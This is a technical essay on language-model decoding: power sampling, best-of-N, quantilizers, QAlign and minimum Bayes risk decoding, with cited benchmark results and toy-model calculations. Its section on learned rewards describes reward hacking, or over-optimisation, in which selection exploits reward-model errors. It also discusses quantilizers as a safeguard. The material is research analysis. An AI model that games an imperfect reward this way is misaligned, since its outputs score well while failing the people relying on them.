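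Power-SMC did about as well as the Metropolis–Hastings sampler in much less time. On MATH500 it scored 71.5% with Qwen2.5-7B and 76.1% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. It took about one and a half times as long as plain sampling, while the Metropolis–Hastings sampler took 28 and 18 times as long, respectively, on the same hardware. Azizi and colleagues report that Power-SMC matched or beat the Metropolis–Hastings sampler in 13 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark.

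The results were less favourable on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied Karan and Du's method, again with an exponent of 4, to Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME problems. On the 90 problems from 2022 to 2024, power sampling solved 10.0%, the same as sampling at a temperature of 0.6 and slightly less than the 11.1% solved by greedy decoding. On the 30 problems from 2025, power sampling solved 13.75%, sampling at 0.6 solved 9.58%, and greedy decoding solved four problems, or 13.33%.

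Power sampling also raised the share of responses without a final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%.

### Why the samplers don't return blanks

An exponent of 4 is far beyond the toy model's tipping point of 1.15, yet the answers didn't get shorter. On MATH500, answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 600 tokens with plain sampling and 679 with power sampling.

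One possible reason is that the power distribution itself favours full answers on these problems, which would require the model to be very certain of most tokens. If an empty answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000, its weight at an exponent of 4 is $10^{-16}$. For 600-token answers to match that weight in total, the normalisers must average at least 0.94 per token. The model must then give its top token a probability of about 98.5% at a typical step, or 97% if the empty answer has a probability of 1 in 100 million. A model might be that certain on easy mathematics, but probably not on harder problems or in ordinary prose.

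The other reason is that the samplers would hardly ever find the blank output, even if it dominated the power distribution. They all draw candidates by sampling tokens at a low temperature, which makes an improbable end token even less likely.

For a 679-token answer, the Metropolis–Hastings sampler draws the first token once at the start, and later rewrites begin at that token only about 0.1 times per answer. If the end token has a probability of 1 in 10,000 as the first token and the best alternative has 0.5, then at a temperature of 0.25 the chance of drawing the end token, which would give a blank answer, is at most about 1 in 600 trillion. In the toy model, the sampler would accept a blank at once if it ever proposed one, and would then almost never leave it.

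Karan and Du found that accuracy rose with the number of rewriting steps and levelled off at about ten. The sampler may have reached the power distribution by then, but accuracy would also level off if the sampler never proposed a blank output. Guo and colleagues describe the standard sampler as slow to move between high-probability regions, and the blank output is an extreme case of such a region.

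The particle method would run into the same obstacle. It is guaranteed to give the right distribution only as the number of candidates grows without limit. With the toy model and an exponent of 2, it would need about 50 million candidates before one was likely to be blank. That candidate would soon hold most of the weight, because a finished text keeps its weight while every unfinished one loses half at each step. Beam search avoids the blank for much the same reason, since it also keeps too few candidates.

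The version of *Scalable Power Sampling* that Zenn and Geiping ran has an extra safeguard. It estimates what would follow a token only for the few most probable candidates, and an end token with a probability of 1 in 10,000 is unlikely to be among them.

These samplers reach loops much more easily, because a loop can begin with an ordinary token. Once the loop is under way, the normalisers are close to 1 and the acceptance rule favours the looping version. A response still looping at the length limit also contains no improbable end token. This may be why repetition roughly doubled on the AIME problems.

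The good benchmark results are therefore evidence about the samplers, but not necessarily about the power distribution they approximate, because an exact sampler might do worse.

### Are likelier answers more often right?

Differentiating the average of any feature $f$ of a text under the power distribution gives a formula that Zenn and Geiping use to interpret sharpening:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \alpha}\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\alpha}\left[f(y)\right] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\alpha}\left(f(y), \log p(y)\right)$$

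If $f$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, raising the exponent a little improves accuracy only when correct answers tend to be more likely than wrong answers to the same question.

They tested this with eight decoders on their Qwen and Olmo models. Two target the power distribution (Scalable Power Sampling and Power-SMC), two search for the mode (beam search and best-of-N with the model's probability as the score), and four work token by token (low temperature, top-k, top-p and a rule that drops tokens below a fixed probability). The six benchmarks were MATH500, GPQA, HumanEval, MMLU, the medical exam MedQA, and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions.

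Across questions within a benchmark, answers with higher probability were usually more likely to be correct. This correlation was strongest on MATH500, but on IFEval it was often strongly negative for base models. Post-trained models had mostly positive correlations, and the choice of decoder made little difference.

These correlations are stronger than they would be for individual answers, because Zenn and Geiping sorted the answers by log-probability into ten groups and correlated the group averages, which removes most of the scatter. Easy questions may also have short, predictable solutions that are more probable and more often right. In that case, the probability could be used to tell which questions the model can answer, but not which of two answers to the same question is better.

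The results for repeated answers to one question support this reading. When 32 answers per question were sampled at a temperature of 0.25, the correlations between probability and correctness were spread evenly around zero, and only MATH500 had a positive average. Questions that the model usually got right tended to have more positive correlations. Sampling at such a low temperature had already excluded most improbable answers, so the test provides little evidence about whether very unlikely answers are wrong.

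Changing a decoder's settings to make its texts more probable almost always succeeded, but accuracy fell about as often as it rose. Switching to another decoder didn't reliably improve accuracy either. Even with the best setting for each benchmark, no decoder consistently beat ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.25.

Two versions of the paper describe the comparison differently. The abstract published by ICML, a machine learning conference, says that power sampling methods "often generate sequences that are both more likely and more correct" than low-temperature sampling, while beam search and best-of-N often give likelier but less correct texts. The full preprint of June 2026 says that power sampling reliably finds likelier texts "which, however, are not always more correct", and stresses that no method is consistently best.

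The two statements about power sampling are compatible, since "often" doesn't mean "always". But the first sounds like a recommendation and the second like a warning. The descriptions of beam search conflict. In the preprint, beam search consistently gave less probable texts than the low-temperature baseline, possibly because the software normalised its scores for length. The preprint's more cautious wording seems the safer summary, since the preprint gives the detailed results.

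### What post-training leaves for temperature to do

Temperature has less effect when the model is already nearly certain of each token. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025, revised 2026) measures this certainty with the branching factor, the exponential of the average entropy per token. A model that always chooses evenly between three tokens has a branching factor of 3.

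In the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, post-trained models had branching factors two to five times lower than their base models. The gap was often widest at the start of an answer, where the factor could fall from 12 in the base model to 1.2 in the post-trained one. In both kinds of model, the branching factor also tended to fall as an answer went on. Replacing the text so far with random tokens made it jump, after which it fell again.

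The post-training stage that reduces the branching factor most varies between models. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, training on example answers reduced it by 42.3% and preference training by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, the reductions were 14.9% and 25.6%.

Yang and colleagues suspect that post-training mainly steers a model towards openings such as "Sure", after which the base model would have been fairly predictable anyway. To test this, they let a small post-trained model supply single words whenever a large base model gave no next word a high probability. Most of the supplied words came early in the answer, and the base model's branching factor fell.

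They then measured accuracy on the science and mathematics part of MMLU under different decoder settings.

| Model | Temperature 0.6, top-p 0.9 | Temperature 1, no truncation | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, base | 78.0% | 63.5% | 18.6% |
| Llama 3 70B, post-trained | 78.5% | 75.9% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 54.0% | 37.0% | 31.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, post-trained | 63.0% | 50.5% | 19.8% |
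| Llama 8B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 66.3% | 59.7% | 10.0% |

At the lower temperature, the two 70B models were almost equally accurate. The base model fell behind only with plain sampling, so on this test low temperature and truncation gave it most of the benefit that the other model got from post-training. The paper describes the effect of decoder settings on post-trained models as typically below 10%, but the post-trained 8B model lost nearly twice that, so temperature still matters for some post-trained models.

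A low branching factor doesn't make any single long answer probable. At 1.2 choices per token, a 500-token answer still has about $4 \times 10^{39}$ effective versions. If these were all equally probable and the model gave an empty answer once in 400,000 samples, the typical rate for Guanaco, its tipping point would be at an exponent of about 1.16. By this rough estimate, post-training limits the effect of token-level temperature but gives little protection against sharpening whole texts.

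## Best-of-N and other ways of choosing among samples

Best-of-N scores whole texts, as sequence-level sharpening does, but it can only return a text it has sampled, which limits how far it can move from the model's distribution. In the toy model, sharpening with an exponent of 2 makes almost every output blank. Best-of-32, with the model's own probability as the score, returns a blank about once in 300 runs.

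### Two limits

A text with probability $p(y)$ turns up $N p(y)$ times on average in $N$ draws, so the chance that it turns up at all is at most $N p(y)$. Since a text has to turn up to win,

$$q(y) \le N\, p(y)$$

and no text becomes more than $N$ times as probable as before. The score plays no part in this argument, so the limit holds for any rule that returns one of $N$ plain samples. It also holds for kinds of text. If one sample in a million contains an insult, best-of-100 returns an insult at most once in 10,000 runs, even if the score favours insults.

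Taking logarithms shows that the KL divergence from the model is at most $\ln N$. Ranking the texts by score gives a tighter limit. Let $u$ be the share of the model's samples that a text outscores. If no single text has much probability, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for a plain sample. The best of $N$ has a rank below $u$ only if all $N$ samples do, which has probability $u^N$, so its rank has density $N u^{N-1}$. The divergence is then

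$$\int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \ln\left(N u^{N-1}\right) du = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

which is 2.50 nats for $N = 32$.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is an upper bound on the divergence. Many earlier papers had treated it as exact. Suppose a model has two equally probable outputs and one has a higher score. Even if best-of-N always returns that one, the divergence is only $\ln 2$, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as $N$ increases. The formula is accurate when the $N$ samples are almost certain to all be different. When the score was a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model's own likelihood, the formula was already too high at about 20 samples for prompts with predictable answers, such as a question about the capital of France.

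Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, bounds a whole family of measures, the Rényi divergences, which have an order $\alpha$:

$$D_\alpha(q \,\|\, p) \le \frac{1}{\alpha - 1} \ln \frac{N^\alpha}{\alpha(N-1)+1}$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 1, this becomes the KL limit. As $\alpha$ grows, the right-hand side tends to $\ln N$ and the left-hand side tends to the logarithm of the largest ratio between $q$ and $p$, which gives the $N$-times limit again.

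### Choosing the likeliest sample

In the toy model, the blank is more probable than any full text, so best-of-N scored by likelihood returns the blank whenever it is among the $N$ samples, which happens with probability $1 - 0.9999^N$.

| Decoder | Blank outputs | KL divergence from the model | Upper bound from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-32 | 0.3% | 0.008 | 2.50 |
| Best-of-1,000 | 9.5% | 0.56 | 5.91 |
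| Best-of-10,000 | 63% | 5.16 | 8.21 |
| Best-of-100,000 | 99.995% | 9.21 | 10.51 |
| Exact search | 100% | 9.21 | None |

(When all the samples are full texts, they tie, and the decoder picks one at random.)

Exact search has no such limit, because it doesn't depend on a text being sampled. If the blank had a probability of one in a trillion, exact search would still return it every time, while best-of-32 would return it at most 32 times in a trillion runs. Greedy decoding has no such limit either. It makes one full text of the toy model certain, raising that text's probability by a factor of about $10^{30}$, yet the output is no worse than a plain sample. The $N$-times limit therefore protects against bad outputs only when they are rare under the model.

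Likelihood-scored best-of-N would need about 6,200 samples from LLaMA-7B, or about 280,000 from Guanaco, for an even chance of drawing an empty answer at the typical rates given earlier. It favours short texts at much smaller $N$, because a 20-token sample scores higher than a 30-token one with the same log-probability per token, regardless of what it leaves out. Zenn and Geiping's finding that likelier answers aren't reliably more correct included this decoder, with $N$ up to 32.

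### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed a decision rule with a very similar limit, for a different purpose. She worried about AI systems that always take the action with the highest estimated utility, because if the utility function leaves something out, that action may be a bizarre one that does great harm. A quantilizer, which follows her rule, starts from a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. It ranks the actions by utility and picks at random from the top fraction $w$ of that distribution. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where she worked, summarises the proposal, which she presented at a workshop in 2016.

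Picking from the top 10% makes each action there ten times as probable as before and rules out the rest. For any cost $c$ that is never negative,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] \le \frac{1}{w}\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[c]$$

so a quantilizer with $w = 0.1$ costs at most ten times as much, on average, as the base distribution, and one with $w = 0.01$ at most 100 times as much. This holds even for costs that the designer never thought of. With $w = 1/N$ it is the same guarantee as the $N$-times limit on best-of-N. MIRI adds that quantilizers are optimal among the strategies that limit costs in this way.

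Beirami and colleagues analyse a decoder they call rewind-and-repeat, which amounts to a quantilizer. It draws samples until one reaches a score threshold. If a fraction $w$ of samples reach the threshold, the decoder needs $1/w$ draws on average, and its KL divergence from the original model is exactly $\ln(1/w)$. They compare it with best-of-N by win rate, the chance that the output scores higher than a new sample drawn directly from the model.

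| Decoder | Average draws | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-32 | 32 | At most 97.0% | At most 2.50 |
| Threshold that 1 in 32 samples reach | 32 | 98.4% | 3.47 |
| Threshold that 1 in 12.1 samples reach | 12.1 | 95.9% | 2.50 |

The threshold gets higher scores than best-of-N for the same number of draws, but lower scores for the same divergence. On the toy model with likelihood as the utility, a quantilizer with $w = 1/10{,}000$ always returns the blank, because the blank alone fills the top fraction. Best-of-10,000 returns it 63% of the time.

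The strength of the guarantee depends on how safe the base distribution is. If ordinary behaviour leads to disaster 1% of the time, a quantilizer with $w = 0.01$ could make disaster certain. MIRI also notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. One difficulty is that the limits multiply, so ten choices in a row, each from the top tenth, could make disaster up to $10^{10}$ times as likely.

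The same thing happens when a decoder chooses among samples block by block. Picking the best of four continuations for each of ten blocks raises the limit from 4 to $4^{10}$, or about a million, so the number of samples per block greatly understates how far the decoder can move from the model's distribution. Beirami and colleagues report that blockwise selection generally reaches a similar trade-off between reward and divergence with a tenth as many samples.

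### When the score is a learned reward

Most users of best-of-N score the samples with a reward model, a second network that predicts human ratings or correctness. Its predictions are sometimes wrong, and a larger $N$ makes the samples more likely to include one of the rare texts whose score is badly wrong.

Suppose a reward model ranks texts correctly, except for one worthless kind that it scores above everything else. This kind makes up 1 in 10,000 samples. If none of the $N$ samples is worthless, the chosen one is better, on average, than a fraction $N/(N+1)$ of the good texts. If any is worthless, best-of-N chooses a worthless sample, with a quality of zero.

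| $N$ | Chance that a worthless text wins | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.91 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.37 |

Quality peaks at around $N = 100$ and then falls, while the reward model's score keeps rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton reported a rise and fall of this kind in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Researchers call this pattern over-optimisation or reward hacking.

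Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out how the damage depends on $N$. Let $\varepsilon$ be the root-mean-square error of the reward model on plain samples. The other quantity they need is coverage, which compares the model with a distribution $\pi^*$ of answers one would like to match:

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{p(y)}\right]$$

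If one plain sample in 20 is correct, and $\pi^*$ is the model's own distribution restricted to correct answers, then $C = 20$. A large $C$ means that the model rarely produces what one wants. For rewards between 0 and 1, and once $N$ is somewhat larger than $C$, best-of-N falls short of $\pi^*$ in true reward by at most a constant times

$$\frac{C \ln(1/\varepsilon)}{N} + \varepsilon\sqrt{N}$$

The first term covers the risk that no good answer turns up, and it shrinks as $N$ grows. The second covers the reward model's errors and follows from the $N$-times limit. If $\Delta(y)$ is the size of the error on a text, then

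$$\mathbb{E}_q[\Delta] = \mathbb{E}_p\left[\frac{q}{p}\,\Delta\right] \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_p\left[\left(\frac{q}{p}\right)^2\right]}\;\varepsilon = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_q\left[\frac{q}{p}\right]}\;\varepsilon \le \varepsilon\sqrt{N}$$

In the example with the worthless texts, the error is 1 on one sample in 10,000, so $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. The bound on the average error is 0.1 at $N = 100$ and 1 at $N = 10{,}000$, while the actual average errors are 0.01 and 0.63. The bound is loose here, but Huang and colleagues construct cases in which the loss grows about as fast as $\sqrt{N}$.

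They also prove that tuning $N$ may not be enough. In some cases the shortfall is on the order of $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ for every $N$, while a better method reduces it to the order of $\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, ignoring constants, these are 0.046 and 0.01. The gap arises because raising $N$ makes a good answer more likely to turn up, but also allows a larger increase in the probability of misjudged texts.

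Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the two jobs. It aims at the distribution

$$p(y)\,\max\left(0,\; \frac{\hat r(y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward model's score, $\beta$ sets how hard to push and $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The algorithm estimates $\lambda$ from $N$ samples, then accepts or rejects samples in proportion to their weights. For example, if scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and $\beta$ is 0.02, then $\lambda$ is 0.8. The method drops every text that scores below 0.8 and makes a text with the top score ten times as probable as before. Drawing more samples improves the approximation but leaves the factor at ten, so the worthless texts in the example would make up only about 0.1% of outputs.

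Huang and colleagues generated 20,000 responses per prompt and compared the two methods at $N = 8{,}192$. The changes in accuracy below are relative to single samples from Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, and cover the smallest and largest of their four reward models.

| Benchmark | Best-of-N, 1.4B reward model | Pessimism, 1.4B | Best-of-N, 7B reward model | Pessimism, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
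| GSM8K (school mathematics) | −5.6% | +0.9% | +13.1% | +12.4% |
| MMLU (mathematics and chemistry) | −5.6% | −0.7% | +16.2% | +21.1% |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | +3.3% | +3.4% | +21.7% | +26.7% |

On GSM8K, choosing from 8,192 samples with the small reward model was worse than taking one at random, but choosing with the large one still helped a good deal. The largest safe $N$ therefore depends heavily on the reward model.

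The evidence for the new method is weaker. Only one difference in the table, for GSM8K with the small reward model, is clearly larger than the margins of error. Huang and colleagues also used the best $\beta$ they found for their method but fixed $N$ for best-of-N, so a well-chosen $N$ would probably narrow the gap. They suspect that best-of-N does well here because each answer is either right or wrong, and their theory predicts that best-of-N is close to optimal in that case. The methods might differ more if the task were to score the quality of whole proofs.

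### Sampling from a fixed target

In *Sample, Don't Search*, Faria and Smith (2025) also fix the target in advance, using the ideal aligned model described earlier, in which a text has probability proportional to $p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. They show that, under strong assumptions, including roughly bell-shaped reward scores, best-of-N approximates the same formula with a $\beta$ that shrinks as $N$ grows. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1, their approximation gives a $\beta$ of about 0.52 for best-of-32 and about 0.32 for best-of-1,024. Using extra computation to draw more samples therefore changes the target distribution, as well as how closely best-of-N approximates it.

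Their method, QAlign, repeatedly rewrites a text from a random position, as Karan and Du's Metropolis–Hastings sampler does, but it draws the new ending by plain sampling. It accepts the result with probability

$$\min\left(1,\; e^{(r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}})/\beta} \times \frac{\text{old length}}{\text{new length}}\right)$$

The model's own probabilities cancel out, so the method works even with a commercial model that returns only text. After many steps, QAlign returns the final answer that appears most often among the texts it has visited.

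Faria and Smith compared it with best-of-N, a simple majority vote and a weighted vote, all of which use plain samples. The weighted vote counts each sample in proportion to $e^{r/\beta}$, so that the weighted samples approximate draws from the same target. All four methods used 1,024 samples from an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, and those that need a reward used the matching Tülu reward model.

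| Benchmark | Best-of-N | Majority vote | Weighted vote | QAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 74.3 | 86.3 | 85.2 | 87.8 |
| MATH500 | 31.6 | 49.4 | 53.0 | 58.0 |
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 57.1 | 59.4 | 62.2 | 62.5 |
| TruthfulQA (misleading questions) | 45.3 | 43.7 | 46.1 | 51.5 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 59.3 | 72.6 | 49.5 | 75.4 |
| Average | 53.5 | 62.3 | 59.2 | 67.1 |

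QAlign beat best-of-N by 13.6 points on average, but a majority vote that ignores the reward model beat it by 8.8. Much of QAlign's gain therefore comes from combining many samples instead of relying on one. The weighted vote is a better test of whether the reward helps. It averages 61.6 against the majority vote's 59.7 on four of the five benchmarks, and falls behind on the overall average only because of the fifth, IFEval.

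The quality of the reward model mattered here too. In a separate test, Faria and Smith trained a reward model specifically on mathematics and used it with Llama 3.1 8B. On GSM8K, best-of-N did better than QAlign at first, but its error rate started to rise once the budget grew large enough. With the general-purpose Tülu reward model, that rise began at a smaller budget.

A fixed target can still be bad because, as Huang and colleagues point out, the exponential places no useful limit on how much a text's probability can grow. At a $\beta$ of 0.5, which Faria and Smith used with the Tülu model, a worthless text that makes up 1 in 10,000 samples would dominate the target if its reward were more than about 4.6 points above that of every other text, since $0.5 \ln 10{,}000 = 4.6$. QAlign might rarely propose such a text. It would then do well partly because it hadn't reached its target, as may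 have happened with the power samplers.

### Choosing the most typical sample

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, which Eikema and Aziz recommend over searching for the mode, scores each sample by how well it agrees with the others. Given samples $y^{(1)}, \ldots, y^{(S)}$ and a measure of similarity $u$, it returns

$$y^* = \arg\max_{h} \; \frac{1}{S} \sum_{s=1}^{S} u\left(y^{(s)}, h\right)$$

where $h$ runs over the same samples. The samples take turns as stand-ins for the correct answer, and the winner is the one that would score best on average. With 30 samples this takes 900 comparisons.

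For the toy model, let the similarity of two texts be the share of positions where their tokens match, with two blanks counting as identical. Two random full texts match at about half of their positions. If a batch of 32 contains one blank, the blank matches only itself and scores 1/32, or 0.03, while each full text scores about 0.5. The decoder could choose a blank only if blanks made up about a third of the batch. Drawing more samples brings in more blanks, but their share stays near 1 in 10,000, so a larger batch makes this decoder less likely to choose one.

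The output of MBR decoding depends heavily on the similarity measure. If only identical texts count as similar, the best choice is the mode, and MBR decoding will return it given enough samples. In the toy model, the blank would be chosen as soon as it appeared twice. Majority voting uses a less strict measure, which counts two texts as similar when they have the same final answer.

In real translation models, Eikema and Aziz found that when an empty translation turned up among 1,000 samples, it appeared only 1.2 times on average. Often the other samples were all different too, so counting copies wouldn't have distinguished the empty one from the rest. Comparing the samples' words does distinguish it, because an empty translation has no words in common with the others.

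They ran the method with 30 samples, using METEOR both as the similarity measure and to score the results against human references. These are the scores on their test sets.

| Translation direction | Single sample | Beam search | MBR decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 20.5 | 34.9 | 31.5 |
| German to English | 26.6 | 39.4 | 37.3 |
| English to Nepali | 30.6 | 31.3 | 34.9 |
| Nepali to English | 12.8 | 17.2 | 16.6 |
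| English to Sinhala | 30.3 | 30.3 | 34.8 |
| Sinhala to English | 13.7 | 18.4 | 17.7 |

MBR decoding always beat single samples, usually by a wide margin. It lost to beam search in both directions for German, where training data were plentiful. For Nepali and Sinhala, it beat beam search on these test sets only when translating out of English. Eikema and Aziz write that it consistently beat beam search for these two languages, which is true of sentences held out from the training data but not of these test sets.

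Beam search can also find texts that sampling seldom produces. On the test sets, its output appeared among 1,000 plain samples for less than half of the sentences translated between English and German, and for less than a tenth of those in the other language pairs. A decoder that picks from 30 samples therefore usually can't return the translation that beam search finds, even if that translation is good.

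### Fitting the similarity measure

A common objection to MBR decoding is that it overfits its similarity measure. If METEOR scores some kind of translation too highly, a decoder that maximises average METEOR will favour that kind, which inflates its METEOR score relative to beam search's. The scores for Nepali and Sinhala may therefore overstate the improvement. The losses for German are harder to dismiss, because MBR decoding had the same advantage there.

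Average similarity, like a reward model, is an imperfect measure of quality, and with more candidates its errors have more chances to affect the choice. A fairer test uses one measure to choose and another to judge, as Faria and Smith's IFEval experiment does. The answers there are open-ended, so instead of a vote they used MBR decoding with ROUGE-1, which measures shared words, while the benchmark checks whether the answer follows the instructions. On this separate measure, choosing by agreement among plain samples scored 72.6, well above the 59.3 for best-of-N with the reward model.

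Weighting the samples by reward lowered the ROUGE-1 version's result to 49.5, which suggests that a few highly rewarded texts dominated the comparison. The experiment doesn't show how much choosing by agreement improves on taking a single sample, or how much of a gain on one translation metric would also appear on another. To find out, researchers would have to score the same outputs with several independent metrics and human raters.

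Choosing by agreement also has a bias that changing the judge would not remove. With the coin that lands heads 60% of the time, we can measure similarity by counting the positions where two sequences match. A sequence then matches a random one with probability 0.6 wherever it has heads and 0.4 wherever it has tails, so more heads means higher expected agreement. If the decoder could consider every sequence instead of just its samples, it would choose 100 heads, which is the mode. MBR decoding rejects the toy model's blank because it is unlike the other outputs, but it can still prefer a bland text that is a little like all of them.

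### What each score gets wrong

Likelihood, reward and agreement can each pick a different bad output from the same batch. Suppose a model answers a question that invites a common misconception, and 32 samples contain four kinds of answer. (The figures are invented.)

| Kind of answer | Samples | Log-probability of each | Reward of each | Share of samples that agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 1 | −9 | 0 | 3% |
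| Common misconception, in various wordings | 18 | About −70 | 0.50 | 56% |
| Correct answer, in various wordings | 12 | About −70 | 0.65 | 38% |
| Long, confident and wrong | 1 | −200 | 0.90 | 3% |

Choosing the most likely sample returns the blank, choosing the sample with the highest reward returns the long wrong answer, and choosing the most common answer returns the misconception. None of these methods returns the correct answer, though more than a third of the samples contain it.

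Without the blank and the long wrong answer, choosing by reward would have given a correct answer. Both are rare, so a smaller $N$ would usually exclude them. But a smaller $N$ wouldn't help when choosing by agreement, because most of the model's answers share the misconception, and a larger $N$ makes them more likely to be the majority of the sample. In Faria and Smith's results, best-of-N beat the simple majority vote only on TruthfulQA, whose questions are designed to mislead, and by just 1.6 points.

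A weighted vote can do better than either reward or agreement alone, but only if $\beta$ suits the reward model. In this batch, the misconception still wins when $\beta$ is 0.5, with a total weight of 49 to the correct answer's 44. At 0.25, the correct answer wins by 162 to 133. At 0.05, the single long wrong answer outweighs all the other answers combined.

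## In what sense a predictor with a decoder is an optimiser

One batch of samples can give a blank, a long falsehood or a common misconception, depending on the score that the decoder uses to choose. The model's probabilities are the same each time, so the preference for one kind of text comes from the decoder. This suggests an argument that a decoder can turn a predictor into an optimiser:

1. An optimiser compares options by a score and returns high-scoring options more often than they would otherwise occur.
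2. A calibrated predictor with plain sampling returns each text about as often as it occurs in the data, whatever its score.
3. Beam search, sequence-level sharpening and best-of-N compare texts by a score and favour the high-scoring ones.
4. A calibrated predictor with one of these decoders is therefore an optimiser, even though its training rewarded only accurate prediction.

The conclusion applies to the model and decoder together. The toy model returns a blank once in 10,000 runs with plain sampling and every time with exact search, even though its probabilities are the same in both cases.

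The definition of an optimiser here is weak. It doesn't require a goal, an understanding of the options or any effect on the world, so a program that sorts exam papers by mark and prints the top one meets it.

### Whole texts and single steps

Some decoders meet the definition only for the choice of the next token.

| Decoder | What it compares | Does it select whole texts by a score? |
|---|---|---|
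| Plain sampling | Nothing | No |
| Greedy decoding, token-level temperature | Next tokens | No, only the next token at each step |
| Beam search | Partial and finished texts | Yes, among those in the beam |
| Best-of-N | Complete samples | Yes, among the N it draws |
| Sequence-level sharpening, exact search | All complete texts | Yes |

Greedy decoding picks the highest-scoring token every time, but in the toy model no text is less probable than the full text it produces. In practice, choosing probable tokens usually leads to probable texts. In the GPT-2 comparison by Holtzman and colleagues, greedy output was far more probable than plain samples of the same length. The text's high probability is a by-product, since greedy decoding never compares whole texts.

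Zenn and Geiping call beam search a global method, while *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) groups it with greedy decoding and low-temperature sampling as a token-level heuristic. Both descriptions are partly right, because on the toy model beam search behaves like greedy decoding up to a width of 8,192 and like exact search beyond that.

### Measuring how strongly a decoder selects

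Best-of-2 and exact search both meet the definition, so a measure of degree is useful. *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, proposes counting the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one achieved and dividing by the number of possible outcomes. The smaller this fraction, the harder it is to reach an outcome this good by chance. The negative base-2 logarithm of the fraction gives the optimisation power in bits.

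*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) replaces the count with a default probability, which is the chance of doing at least as well without any optimisation. For a decoder, the natural default is a plain sample from the model. With a score $s$, the selection strength of a text $y$ is then

$$S(y) = -\log_2 \Pr_{y' \sim p}\left[s(y') \ge s(y)\right]$$

If one plain sample in four scores at least as well as the output, the strength is 2 bits.

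In the toy model, with likelihood as the score, the empty text scores higher than any other text, and 1 sample in 10,000 is empty. The empty text therefore has a selection strength of $\log_2 10{,}000 = 13.3$ bits. Every sample scores at least as well as a full text, so a full text has a selection strength of zero.

The same calculation works for real models. When the empty text is the mode, its typical probability is 1 in 9,000 for LLaMA-7B and 1 in 400,000 for Guanaco, so finding it takes 13 bits and 19 bits respectively. In word inflection, where the mode had a probability of about 0.54 and was usually right, finding it takes only 0.9 bits, because a search selects very little when it returns an ordinary sample.

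### Why the KL divergence gives a different order

The KL divergence from the model also measures how much a decoder changes the output, but it can rank decoders in the opposite order. The table covers decoders that always return the same text. It uses likelihood as the score and gives both measures in bits. The coin lands heads 60% of the time, and each of its texts is 100 flips long.

| Text that the rule always returns | Selection strength | KL divergence |
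|---|---|---|
| Toy model: the blank | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Toy model: one particular full text | 0 | 100 |
| Coin: 100 heads | 73.7 | 73.7 |
| Coin: one particular sequence with 80 heads | 15.9 | 85.4 |
| Coin: one particular sequence with 60 heads | 0.9 | 97.1 |

Among rules that always return one fixed text, the rule that returns the mode selects most strongly for likelihood and departs least from the model. A rule that always returns $y$ has a divergence of $-\log_2 p(y)$, which rises as $y$ becomes less probable. Its selection strength is largest at the mode, because no text scores higher, and falls or stays the same as $y$ becomes less probable. The two measures are equal at the mode if no other text ties with it.

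The divergence measures every change to the output distribution, whether or not it affects the score. For example, a decoder that always returns the same full text from the toy model removes 100 bits of variety without increasing likelihood. Selection strength measures only the rise in rank, so it doesn't include the lost variety.

If a decoder's output is random, its strength can be averaged over many runs. When no texts tie, plain sampling averages 1.44 bits rather than zero, because half of all samples score above the median by luck. Best-of-32 averages 5.9 bits, and each doubling of $N$ adds about one more bit. These figures are the same for any score without ties, even a random number attached to each text, so a high selection strength doesn't show that the score means anything.

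Selection strength also depends only on the order of the scores. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out that the second-best of three outcomes gets the same number of bits whether it is almost as good as the best or almost as bad as the worst. The post also tries measures that include the size of the differences, but these have other problems. One of them changes whenever somebody adds an extremely bad outcome to the list, even one that never happens.

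The strength also does not depend on how the decoder found the text. A program that ignores the prompt and prints nothing scores 13.3 bits on the toy model without doing any search. We have to look at more than one output to tell such a program from an optimiser.

### Does every decoder optimise something?

One objection to the argument is that plain sampling is an optimiser too. Ji and colleagues present the common decoders as solutions to a single problem. At each step, the decoder picks the distribution $q$ over next tokens that maximises

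$$\sum_v q(v)\, s(v) - \lambda\, \Omega(q)$$

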